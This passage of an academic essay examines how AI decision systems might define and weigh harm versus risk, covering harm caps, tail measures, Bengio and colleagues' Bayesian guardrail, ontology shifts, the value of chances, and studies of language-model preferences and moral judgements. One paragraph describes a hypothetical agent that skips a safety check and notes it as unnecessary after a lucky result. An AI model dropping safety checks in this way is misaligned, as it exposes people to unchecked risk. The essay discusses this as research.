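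| | Expected harm | Chance of a harm of 5 or more | Average harm in the worst 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Trolley | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| Crane | 0.6 | 1% | 60 |

A system that minimises expected harm picks the crane. If the designer instead forbids any action with more than a 5 per cent chance of a harm of 5 or more, she rules out only the trolley. The system then needs another way to choose between the crane and having the worker carry the crate. If she tells the system to minimise the average harm in the worst 1 per cent of cases, it ranks the crane last and has the worker carry the crate.

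The cap has some weaknesses. It treats every harm above the line alike, so it would permit a 4 per cent chance of killing the worker but forbid a 10 per cent chance of breaking his toe. It also depends on what counts as one action. Using the crane once is well within the limit, but six independent uses exceed it, with about a 5.9 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of crushing at least one hand.

The tail average takes account of severity, but somebody has to choose the size of the tail. In the worst 10 per cent of cases, the average harm from the crane is only 6, because nothing goes wrong in nine tenths of those cases, so the trolley now looks worst. If the tail covers all the cases, the tail average is the same as expected harm. Kallus uses the same measure, called conditional value at risk, to average over the people a policy affects worst rather than over the possible outcomes for one person.

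A designer can also cap expected counterfactual harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) does this for software that helps a human expert classify cases. The software does harm when an expert using it misclassifies a case they would have got right alone. The user chooses a maximum, and the method searches for settings that keep the average harm below it.

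Another possibility is to weight the probabilities. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, a manufacturer has to decide how fast its driverless cars should go. A trip at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the driver, and going at 80 per cent of the limit halves that chance. Because death is so bad, the slower car has higher expected utility and lower expected harm, but most people prefer the faster one. Beckers and colleagues can explain this preference by treating the tiny probability as zero. But people also exaggerate some small probabilities. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result. So this approach may be better for predicting how people will react to a risk than for deciding what a system should do.

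### The danger that was there anyway

Rules based only on an action's risk profile have a further problem, because part of the risk may come from something other than the system. Suppose a designer forbids a medical system to take any action with more than a 5 per cent chance of the patient's death. Half the patients with the disease in our example die if untreated and a fifth die if treated, so the system may neither treat them nor leave them untreated.

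Richens and colleagues make the same point with an investor. Alice has put $80 into the stock market and expects to get back $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever happens. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a possible loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises the variance of the return never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty, even though the trade could only make Alice better off. The trade doesn't change the variance, and the assistant can always score better on its objective by resizing or cancelling the investment. An assistant that penalises counterfactual harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces her expected return.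 It increases the investment or makes the trade, depending on how heavily it weights harm.

They also prove a more general result about objectives that depend only on the context, the action and its outcome, and not on what would have happened otherwise. Under fairly mild conditions, for any such objective, the environment can change so that a system pursuing it will choose a needlessly harmful action, even if its designers retrain it. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would have had at least as high an expected utility and done less harm. For example, designers might teach a medical system to avoid the harsh drug by penalising deaths that follow it. If a new strain of the disease made the gentle drug the one that kills people directly, while the survival rates stayed the same, the penalty would push the system towards the more harmful drug.

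This is a strong argument for giving such a system a causal model, if we accept the definition of harm it rests on. A doctor who agrees with the interventionist approach would say that the two drugs have the same survival rate, so neither is better if survival is all that matters. The theorem also concerns particular changes in the environment and doesn't establish how often they occur.

### A guardrail for a system that may be wrong

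A system may not know how likely an action is to cause harm, because it has several theories about how the world works and they give different probabilities. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail for this case. It checks each action before the system takes it, and rejects the action if the probability of harm might be too high.

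They explain the idea with a committee of wise people. Every member has a theory that fits the evidence, one of them is right, and nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates, the majority may drown out the member who correctly predicts a disaster. If it goes by the highest estimate, it can't underestimate the danger, but one very implausible theory could veto everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for a theory that is both cautious and plausible, namely the one with the highest value of

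(probability of the theory given the data) × (probability of harm if the theory is true).

The guardrail then uses that theory's probability of harm. Suppose someone assures a household robot that a revolver is empty and asks it to point the gun at a sleeping person and pull the trigger. The robot has three theories.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of death if it is true | Product |
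|---|---|---|---|
| The gun is empty | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| It holds one bullet | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.015 |
| It holds six bullets | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 |

The average probability of death is 0.015 + 0.010 = 2.5 per cent, so a robot that used the average and had a 5 per cent limit would pull the trigger. The guardrail instead uses the theory with the highest product, 0.015, which is that the gun holds one bullet. Under that theory the probability of death is about 17 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the action.

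The main guarantee is that, after enough observations, the guardrail's estimate won't be lower than the true probability of harm. This is because the true theory eventually becomes the most probable one, so another theory can have a higher product only if it gives a higher probability of harm.

That guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those the system considers and the observations are independent samples from a source that doesn't change. The result also doesn't specify how many observations are enough. If the revolver holds six bullets, the robot's estimate of 17 per cent is far too low. For data that aren't independent, Bengio and colleagues derive bounds that hold only with a certain probability, and in general a tighter bound is less likely to hold.

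Whether a risk counts as a harm under the guardrail depends on how the designer writes the safety specification. Bengio and colleagues use "harm" for any violation of that specification, treat it as something that either happens or doesn't, and leave open which definition of harm a designer should adopt. If the specification mentions only death and injury, the guardrail blocks the robot from pulling the trigger because someone might be killed or injured. But a designer could also write a specification that forbids pulling the trigger of a loaded gun aimed at a person. Imposing the risk would then count as a harm even if no one was hurt.

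The guardrail treats harm as all or nothing, so it also has some of the weaknesses of a cap. A broken toe and a crushed hand count equally if both violate the specification. The designer still needs a source of information about harm for the system to learn from, a problem Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. They do consider the possibility that this information is unreliable, as when an agent reaches an unusual state of the world in which harm has occurred but the record indicates none.

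### Harm and risk in the AI Act proposal

The European Commission's proposal for the EU AI Act similarly separates harm from risk. A passage from its preamble, which Beckers and colleagues quote, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they "pose a high risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, based on both the severity of the possible harm and its probability. On the natural reading, the harm may happen later, and the risk is a reason to regulate the system now. A diagnostic system could be high-risk for as long as a hospital used it and never harm a patient.

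The passage gives no rule for combining severity with probability, so we can't use it to decide whether the crane is riskier than the trolley. It also doesn't define harm, and the Commission recorded that stakeholders wanted a definition. The missing definition matters because the passage mentions fundamental rights. If people have a right to be treated with dignity, and Placani is correct that exposing someone to danger can violate it, a system might harm a person's rights by the way it exposes her to a risk, even if she is never injured.

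## Whether a more accurate probabilistic model changes what counts as harm

All these rules take the system's probabilities as given, but developers keep improving the world models that produce them. After an upgrade, a system may refuse an action it used to allow. An upgrade can change several things, so someone reading the system's log could easily be wrong to conclude that its concept of harm now covers risks as well as injuries.

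Imagine a household robot that monitors Shooter's game and scores Target's death at 600. If its developers gave it a camera that shows where the bullet is, its estimate of the probability that Target dies would go from one in six to either zero or one, and the expected harm from 100 to either 0 or 600, but death would still be the only harm on its list. If they told it to step in whenever the chance of a death is above 5 per cent, they would be giving it a new rule for weighing the same harm. They would change what counts as harm if they instead added an item to the list, so that the robot records a harm whenever somebody plays Russian roulette on Target, even if she wakes up unhurt.

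We can't tell which change they made by watching what the robot does before Shooter pulls the trigger, because on any sensible view it should try harder to stop a game with five bullets than a game with one. A better test holds the outcome fixed and varies the risk. We could give the robot the records of two nights on which Target woke up unhurt, one after a game with one bullet and the other after a game with five. If it scores both nights at zero, it counts only outcomes, however sophisticated its probabilities are, whereas a worse score for the five-bullet night would show that it counts exposure.

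### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

Sometimes developers replace an agent's whole world model, and the old list of harms no longer fits the new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If they later give the agent a model based on quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, its goal may refer to something the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because a model's ontology is its stock of possible states and objects.

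His solution keeps the goal unchanged and translates the new states into old ones. Let *U* be the utility function that the programmers wrote for the old model. A translation φ maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state *s* is *U*(φ(*s*)).

De Blanc chooses φ by checking how well each model can stand in for the other. If a state of the new model is translated into the old one, and the old model's prediction of what an action will do is translated back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also give matching predictions of what the agent's sensors will show. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches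 for the φ that minimizes the total.

He tried this on an agent that models its world as a corridor with four places and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The corridor actually has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends with the ends, the second place with the old second place, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle place almost evenly between the old second and third places, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The agent's goal stays the same, because the right-hand end still has a utility of 1 and everywhere else has 0.

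The new middle place, which is divided between two old ones, is easy to score here because both old places have a utility of 0. But suppose the old second place had a utility of 4 and the old third place a utility of 8. The natural way to give the new place a single utility is to average the two, weighted by the probabilities, which gives about 6. De Blanc leaves this step implicit, but it determines what happens to a harm score.

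Suppose the robot's old model of Roulette has two states, one in which Target is dead (a harm of 600) and one in which she is unhurt (a harm of 0). The new model adds a state in which the cylinder is spinning. If φ translates this as "dead" with a probability of one sixth and "unhurt" with a probability of five sixths, its score is

1/6 × 600 + 5/6 × 0 = 100.

This is just the expected harm, so the spin's whole score comes from the death it might lead to. The new model may also have a separate state for being unhurt after a round of roulette. φ translates that state as "unhurt", the old model's only state in which Target was alive and well, so it scores 0. A system that counted only outcomes before the upgrade therefore still does, however detailed the new model is.

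In this example, we assumed that de Blanc's probabilities, which measure how closely a new state behaves like each of the old ones, match the probabilities of what will happen next for a spinning cylinder. We also assumed that the designer scores only the end of the night. If she added up the scores of every state along the way, a fatal round would carry a penalty of 100 for the spin and 600 for the death, which is the double counting described earlier.

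A more cautious designer might score each new state by the worst old state it could correspond to. The spin would then score 600, the same as a death. This new rule for weighing harms makes the robot far more careful, but it adds no new harms to the list, so Target's quiet night still scores 0.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would be too slow for large models. He also leaves open whether an agent should treat uncertainty about which model is correct differently from uncertainty about the state of the world. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail treats the two differently, since it relies on a single cautious theory.

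### Counting chances among the things that matter

If a designer wants exposure to count, she has to put it into the utility function herself. In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) describe a way to do this. Suppose you drive home from work and find that one of your wheels is so loose that only great luck kept it from coming off on the motorway. Standard decision theory implies that the risk you ran is in no way undesirable now that you are safely home. This follows from a principle Stefánsson and Bradley call Chance Neutrality, which holds that once we know whether something happened, we should be indifferent to the chance it had of happening. A robot that scores both of Target's quiet nights at zero satisfies this principle.

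They argue that a rational person need not accept it, and their argument begins with a proof. The value of facing a round of Roulette is the average of the two ways it can end, weighted by how strongly we believe in each:

value of the round = credence in death × value of dying after a 1/6 chance of death + credence in survival × value of surviving after a 1/6 chance of death

They then use David Lewis's Principal Principle, which holds that if you know the objective chance of an event, your credence in it should equal that chance. The credences in the formula are therefore 1/6 and 5/6. Chance Neutrality lets us cross out "after a 1/6 chance of death" in both places, which leaves the values of dying and surviving, −600 and 0. The round is then worth −100. In general, the two principles together imply that a gamble is worth the sum of its prizes' values, each multiplied by its chance, which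 Stefánsson and Bradley call Linearity. So if rationality requires the Principal Principle but doesn't require Linearity, it can't require Chance Neutrality.

Their main argument against Linearity comes from a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose that a woman, however rich she is, would turn down a coin toss that would lose her $10 or win her $11. According to Linearity, her caution has to come from the value of money to her. The 11th dollar she might win must be worth at most 10/11 as much to her as the 10th dollar she might lose. The same reasoning applies when she is $21 richer, and again $21 after that, so the value of each extra dollar falls so quickly that she would have to turn down a toss that would lose her $145 or win her an infinite amount. Yet it seems rational to refuse the small bet and take the enormous one.

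The argument requires only that someone could refuse the small bet at every level of wealth without being irrational, even if hardly anyone would. A simple explanation of such a person's choices is that she dislikes the gamble itself.

People sometimes care about chances in other ways. Besides the mountain climber who wants some danger, Stefánsson and Bradley describe a son who doesn't want a particular watch but is outraged when his father decides to give it to a sibling. He is satisfied when his father tosses a coin for it instead, because he wanted an equal chance of getting it.

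A defender of Chance Neutrality could describe the outcomes more finely and say that "no watch, but fair treatment" is a better outcome than "no watch and unfair treatment". The philosopher John Broome has proposed this kind of redescription. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that it saves the principle only formally, because the chance is now part of the description. A designer who lists "alive after a round of roulette" as a different outcome from "alive" also saves the principle only formally, by including the chance in the description.

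They prefer to put the chances in openly. In their framework, a complete description of a possible world covers both what happens in it and what the chances were. The designer of our robot could then charge an amount *c*(*p*) for exposing someone to a chance *p* of death, whatever happens afterwards. The total for a round is

*p* × (600 + *c*(*p*)) + (1 − *p*) × *c*(*p*) = 600*p* + *c*(*p*).

If we subtract 20 for one bullet, this function gives 120, the same result as when we subtracted 20 for playing. But because the amount subtracted now depends on the chance, the same function also covers games with two bullets or five. That amount needn't rise in proportion to the chance. Bradley argues in *Ellsberg’s Paradox and the Value of Chances* that chances, like money, may have diminishing marginal utility.

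This changes what the robot counts as bad, but it doesn't show that exposure is bad for Target. Stefánsson and Bradley say they don't think chances are objectively or universally valuable, only that a person may reasonably treat them as ultimate goods. The robot would be acting on its designer's concern about Target's exposure, which Target may not share. The designer might not even think of the penalty as representing a harm. If she agrees with McCarthy that Target has a right not to be put at risk, she could use the same number to represent a wrong, and someone reading the code couldn't tell which she meant unless she had documented it.

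They also reject Linearity only for objective chances, not for credences. If the robot assigns a probability of one in six only because it doesn't know where the bullet is, their argument gives it no reason to count any harm on a night when Target slept safely.

### A thousand residents and ten victims

A larger example shows how risk estimates change as the model improves. Suppose a factory wants to release a chemical that will make ten of a town's 1,000 residents seriously ill, and it asks an AI system to assess the release. The system's first model has only an average rate for the whole town, so it gives everyone a risk of 1 per cent. A second model uses a blood marker, and gives the 100 residents who have it a risk of 10 per cent each and the other 900 no risk. A perfect model identifies the ten residents who will become ill.

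| | Coarse model | Finer model | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Risk to each of them | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Expected victims | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| People with a risk above 5% | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Total harm if risk counts and injury absorbs it (1 = one illness) | 19.9 | 19 | 10 |

In real life, the second model might have changed the estimate to eight or thirteen victims. We are supposing that it didn't, so the only change is in the system's information about who the victims will be.

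A system that minimises expected harm has no reason to treat the release differently under any of the three models. A system that forbids actions giving anyone more than a 5 per cent risk permits the release under the coarse model and forbids it under the other two. The rule is the same in each case, even though it appears stricter under the other two models, and illness is still the only harm. The release passes under the coarse model because that model lacks the information to distinguish between residents and assigns them all the same risk. A factory seeking permission therefore has an incentive to use the coarse model, which is a good reason for a regulator not to let the factory choose.

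The bottom row shows the total harm if exposure is itself a harm. On the absorption view, the total is 10 + 990 × 0.01 = 19.9 under the coarse model, 10 + 90 × 0.1 = 19 under the finer one, and 10 under the perfect one. The total falls by almost half between the coarse model and the perfect one, yet the same ten people are ill and nobody else is better off.

Finkelstein could say that the coarse figures were wrong about who was at risk, but she would then have to say which model groups people correctly, which is the reference class problem again.

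The example also suggests that greater accuracy may eventually shift the focus from risk profiles back to outcomes. A very crude system that predicted only the most likely result for each resident would predict no illness at all, because everyone is 99 per cent likely to stay well. Giving that system probabilities is a great improvement, because it can then take account of the ten victims, and at this stage risk profiles do become more important. As the model gets better still, however, the probabilities move towards zero and one, and the profile contains less and less besides the outcome. With a perfect model, a cap, an average and a tail measure would all use the same list of ten names.

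### When the system knows more than the people at risk

Suppose the factory's system has the finer model, but the residents have only read in the local paper that the risk is 1 per cent. Does a woman with the marker face a risk of 1 per cent or 10 per cent?

If the residents' evidence determines the risk, the factory has imposed a risk of only 1 per cent on her. That would be a poor defence if she later found out that the factory had an estimate of 10 per cent on its computer. If the system's evidence determines the risk, hers rose tenfold when somebody ran the blood tests through the model, although nothing about the chemical or the woman had changed. It is odd for a harm to grow in this way, and Rowe's interference objection applies here.

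The system's evidence is much more plausible, though, as a basis for deciding what the factory owes her. A reasonable factory owner would read the output of his own system, so Oberdiek, Handfield and Pisciotta would all use its figure. The better model therefore gives the factory new duties, including at least a duty to warn the 100 people with the marker. If the blood tests were cheap, the factory may even have had a duty to get the model. The factory can have these duties even if the model didn't make the risk more harmful.

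The woman may also have information that the system lacks. If her doctor has already told her that she has the marker, the easiest way for the factory to improve its model is to ask her.

A system with nearly perfect foresight resembles Stefánsson and Bradley's oracle, which reliably tells you both that a coin has an even chance of landing heads and that it will land heads. You should then be certain of heads and ignore the chance, so the Principal Principle doesn't apply to people with this kind of information. A system that followed Chance Neutrality would also ignore the chance in its evaluations, like the guardian who pays nothing once Rowe's perfect predictor has made its prediction. A system that valued chances might predict with certainty that a resident would stay well and still count her chance of falling ill against the release. That is coherent if a chance can be real when the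 result is already known.

Perhaps no model could identify the victims in advance. Suppose the illness starts with a random molecular event, so that even complete knowledge would leave each person with the marker at a 10 per cent chance of illness. The improvement would then stop at the second column. There might be seven victims or thirteen, and no amount of data would let the system predict the number. It would always need a rule for choosing between risk profiles. In *Chance as a Guide to Life*, Bradley argues that when two actions have the same two possible results, we should choose the one that gives the better result the higher chance. If another process would lower these residents' chance of illness from 10 per cent to 8, the factory should use it.

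This rule is compatible with every view of risk harm, because it doesn't settle whether the people who stay well have suffered anything. Adler's doubt about irreducible chances still applies to them. A designer who wants to count only irreducible chances as harms would also have trouble identifying them, because a model that can't get below 10 per cent gives the same figure whether it has reached the limit of what anyone could know or just lacks the right blood test.

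### How language models value lotteries

If a system has a separate world model and harm score, we can read the score to see what it counts as harm. A large language model has no separate score to read, so researchers have to infer what it values from its answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew pairs from 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models to choose which they preferred. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they varied the order of the options. They then assigned utilities to the outcomes to best predict each model's choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

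Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries. Some stated the odds, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Others described an uncertain event, such as an election, and left the model to estimate the odds. For each lottery, they compared the utility implied by the model's choices with the average utility of the possible results. The gap was smaller in more capable models. For lotteries without stated odds, the correlation between the size of the gap and a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was −0.676. A correlation of that size accounts for a little under half of the variation between models, so the trend can have many exceptions.

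Another of their experiments tested something close to Bowen's question of whether people want safety only for the sake of something else. It used 20 scenarios, each with two starting positions and two possible endings. One position might lead to the good ending 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The more capable the model, the better its utilities fitted the hypothesis that the starting positions mattered only because of where they led. The fit was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion.

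So the more capable models come closer to treating a chance as worth what it is a chance of. It is tempting to conclude that they wouldn't count an unrealised risk as a harm, but this doesn't follow, because the proof by Stefánsson and Bradley works in only one direction. Suppose a model gives surviving a round of Roulette a utility of −20 and dying in one a utility of −500. The round is then worth

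1/6 × (−500) + 5/6 × (−20) = −100,

exactly what Linearity requires if death without any roulette scores −600. The model would pass the lottery test perfectly while still counting a loss of 20 against a night on which nobody was hurt. These are strange utilities, since they make death less bad if it comes after a risk, but the absorption view has much the same feature. To detect them, we have to ask about the survivor separately.

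The method is also open to doubt, because a model that doesn't clearly prefer either outcome often picks the same letter whichever way round the options are. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, and they show that averaging over both orders makes the utilities better at predicting other choices. That is reasonable evidence, although averaging would also cancel out a mere habit of picking one letter.

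A more serious limitation is that these are stated preferences. The model chooses between two descriptions, and nothing happens as a result. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes this point about the study and instead examines how models choose between real tasks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the original procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing, but the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. Its four groups of outcomes concerned religions, animals, countries and policies, so it didn't replicate the lottery results.

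A different problem arises when a model has to put numbers on what somebody else wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested systems that ask a language model how much a particular person would pay for something. Someone who would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another should be willing to pay $20 to swap the second for the first. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. A planner might ask a model how much a resident would pay to avoid a 1 per cent chance of illness. If the model's answers are inconsistent, a harm score built from them may depend on which questions the planner asked.

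### Judging the lucky and the unlucky

Psychologists have tested people on cases much like our two nights, in which agents take similar risks with different results. It seems unfair to blame someone more for a result he didn't control, a problem philosophers call moral luck. According to a review by Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, people judge how *wrong* an act is mainly by what the agent wanted and believed. Their judgments of blame and punishment depend much more on whether the harm occurred and how bad it was.

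Kneer and Machery (2018), in *No luck for moral luck*, found that the outcome affects judgments about punishment more than judgments about wrongness, blame or permissibility. When each participant read about only one agent, the outcome affected all four judgments, largely because participants thought the unlucky agent had been more negligent. Kneer and Machery attribute this to perceived probability, since participants who read that the harm had occurred tended to think it had been more likely.

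In *They should have known better*, participants judged a driver. The outcome only slightly affected how much they blamed her or how wrong they thought she was, but most punished her severely only if she had been negligent and the outcome was bad. Nobes and Panagiotaki report a similar pattern in the punishment of an agent who may or may not have harmed a suspected intruder.

These results help to separate a change in probability from a change in the concept of harm. If someone raises her estimate of the risk from one in six to one in three because she knows the gun fired, her concept of harm may be the same as before. An AI system that reviews accidents could make the same mistake. The remedy is to judge each decision by the probability the system recorded *before* it acted, rather than by a new estimate made once the result is known.

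Language models learn from text written by people with these habits, and their mistakes may affect more decisions if they keep notes. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examines whether luck affects an agent's next decision through the lessons a language model writes for it. Suppose an agent skips a safety check, nothing goes wrong, and it writes down that the check is unnecessary. That one lucky result will lower its estimate of the danger next time. Someone who looked only at its behaviour might think it had stopped caring about risk.

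Other recent work compares models' moral verdicts with people's. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models about patients whose own harmful behaviour had contributed to their illness. The models held the patients responsible for that behaviour about as much as people do, but did not use that assessment when allocating treatment. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars, so a verdict can depend on whether a person or a machine was driving as well as on the danger and the damage.

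*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeated a study of how people judge negligence, this time with language models. Under the Hand Formula, an economic test, someone is negligent if she omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. If a £50 guard rail would prevent a 10 per cent chance of a £1,000 injury, then leaving it out is negligent, whether or not other firms fit one. The models' judgements, like those of the human participants, depended more on whether the precaution was normal than on its costs and benefits. Textbooks emphasise costs and benefits, so the models probably didn't get this from memorised legal rules. A designer who replaced an explicit calculation of risk with a language model's judgement of negligence would therefore be changing the rule for weighing harms, perhaps without realising it.

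The results of any one of these studies may not generalise. In an older comparison, *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight psychological experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. How closely the models matched people varied from one experiment to the next. All four models are long out of date, but there is still no reason to assume that a model that resembles us on responsibility will also resemble us on luck.

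### From what a model says to what it does

A model's verbal judgments are good evidence of how it uses words like "harm" and "negligent". That usage matters in itself because it affects the advice people get when they ask the model about a near miss. But verbal judgments are much weaker evidence of what guides the model when it acts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the papers mostly test whether a model matches human judgments on carefully chosen cases. A model can pass such a test by repeating what people usually write about drunk drivers and guns fired on empty chambers.

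Even as a test of how a model uses words, we wouldn't learn much from a single question about Roulette. An experimenter should vary the number of bullets and the outcome separately, and give the model each version in a fresh conversation, since outcome effects in people are clearest when they read only one version. She should also reword the story. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists the framing of outcomes among the factors that change people's views of what is permissible. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method, altering stories in which the narrator may have behaved badly and checking whether four models change their verdicts. If a model's harm score for an unhurt Target changes more with the wording than with the number of bullets, we can learn very little about risk from it.

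Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple statistical tools, to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity. In larger models, the predictions were nearly as good as those from fitting the choices directly. But they trained the probes on the same stated choices, so this result can't show whether the utilities guide anything else the model does.

A better test would give the model a limited budget in a simulation and let it spend some of that budget on stopping Shooter. Suppose a sensor that the model has good reason to trust shows that Shooter's chamber is empty. If the model spends money to stop her anyway, it may be counting exposure as a harm, but it may instead distrust the sensor or object to what Shooter is doing. The experimenter could check for distrust by running the game with nobody in the bed. To check whether the model objects to Shooter's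 conduct, she could replace Shooter with the rotten tree and have the sensor show that it will stay up all night. A model that spends money to stop Shooter but not to prop up the tree is probably responding to a wrong, since the tree threatens Target with the same injury without wronging anyone.
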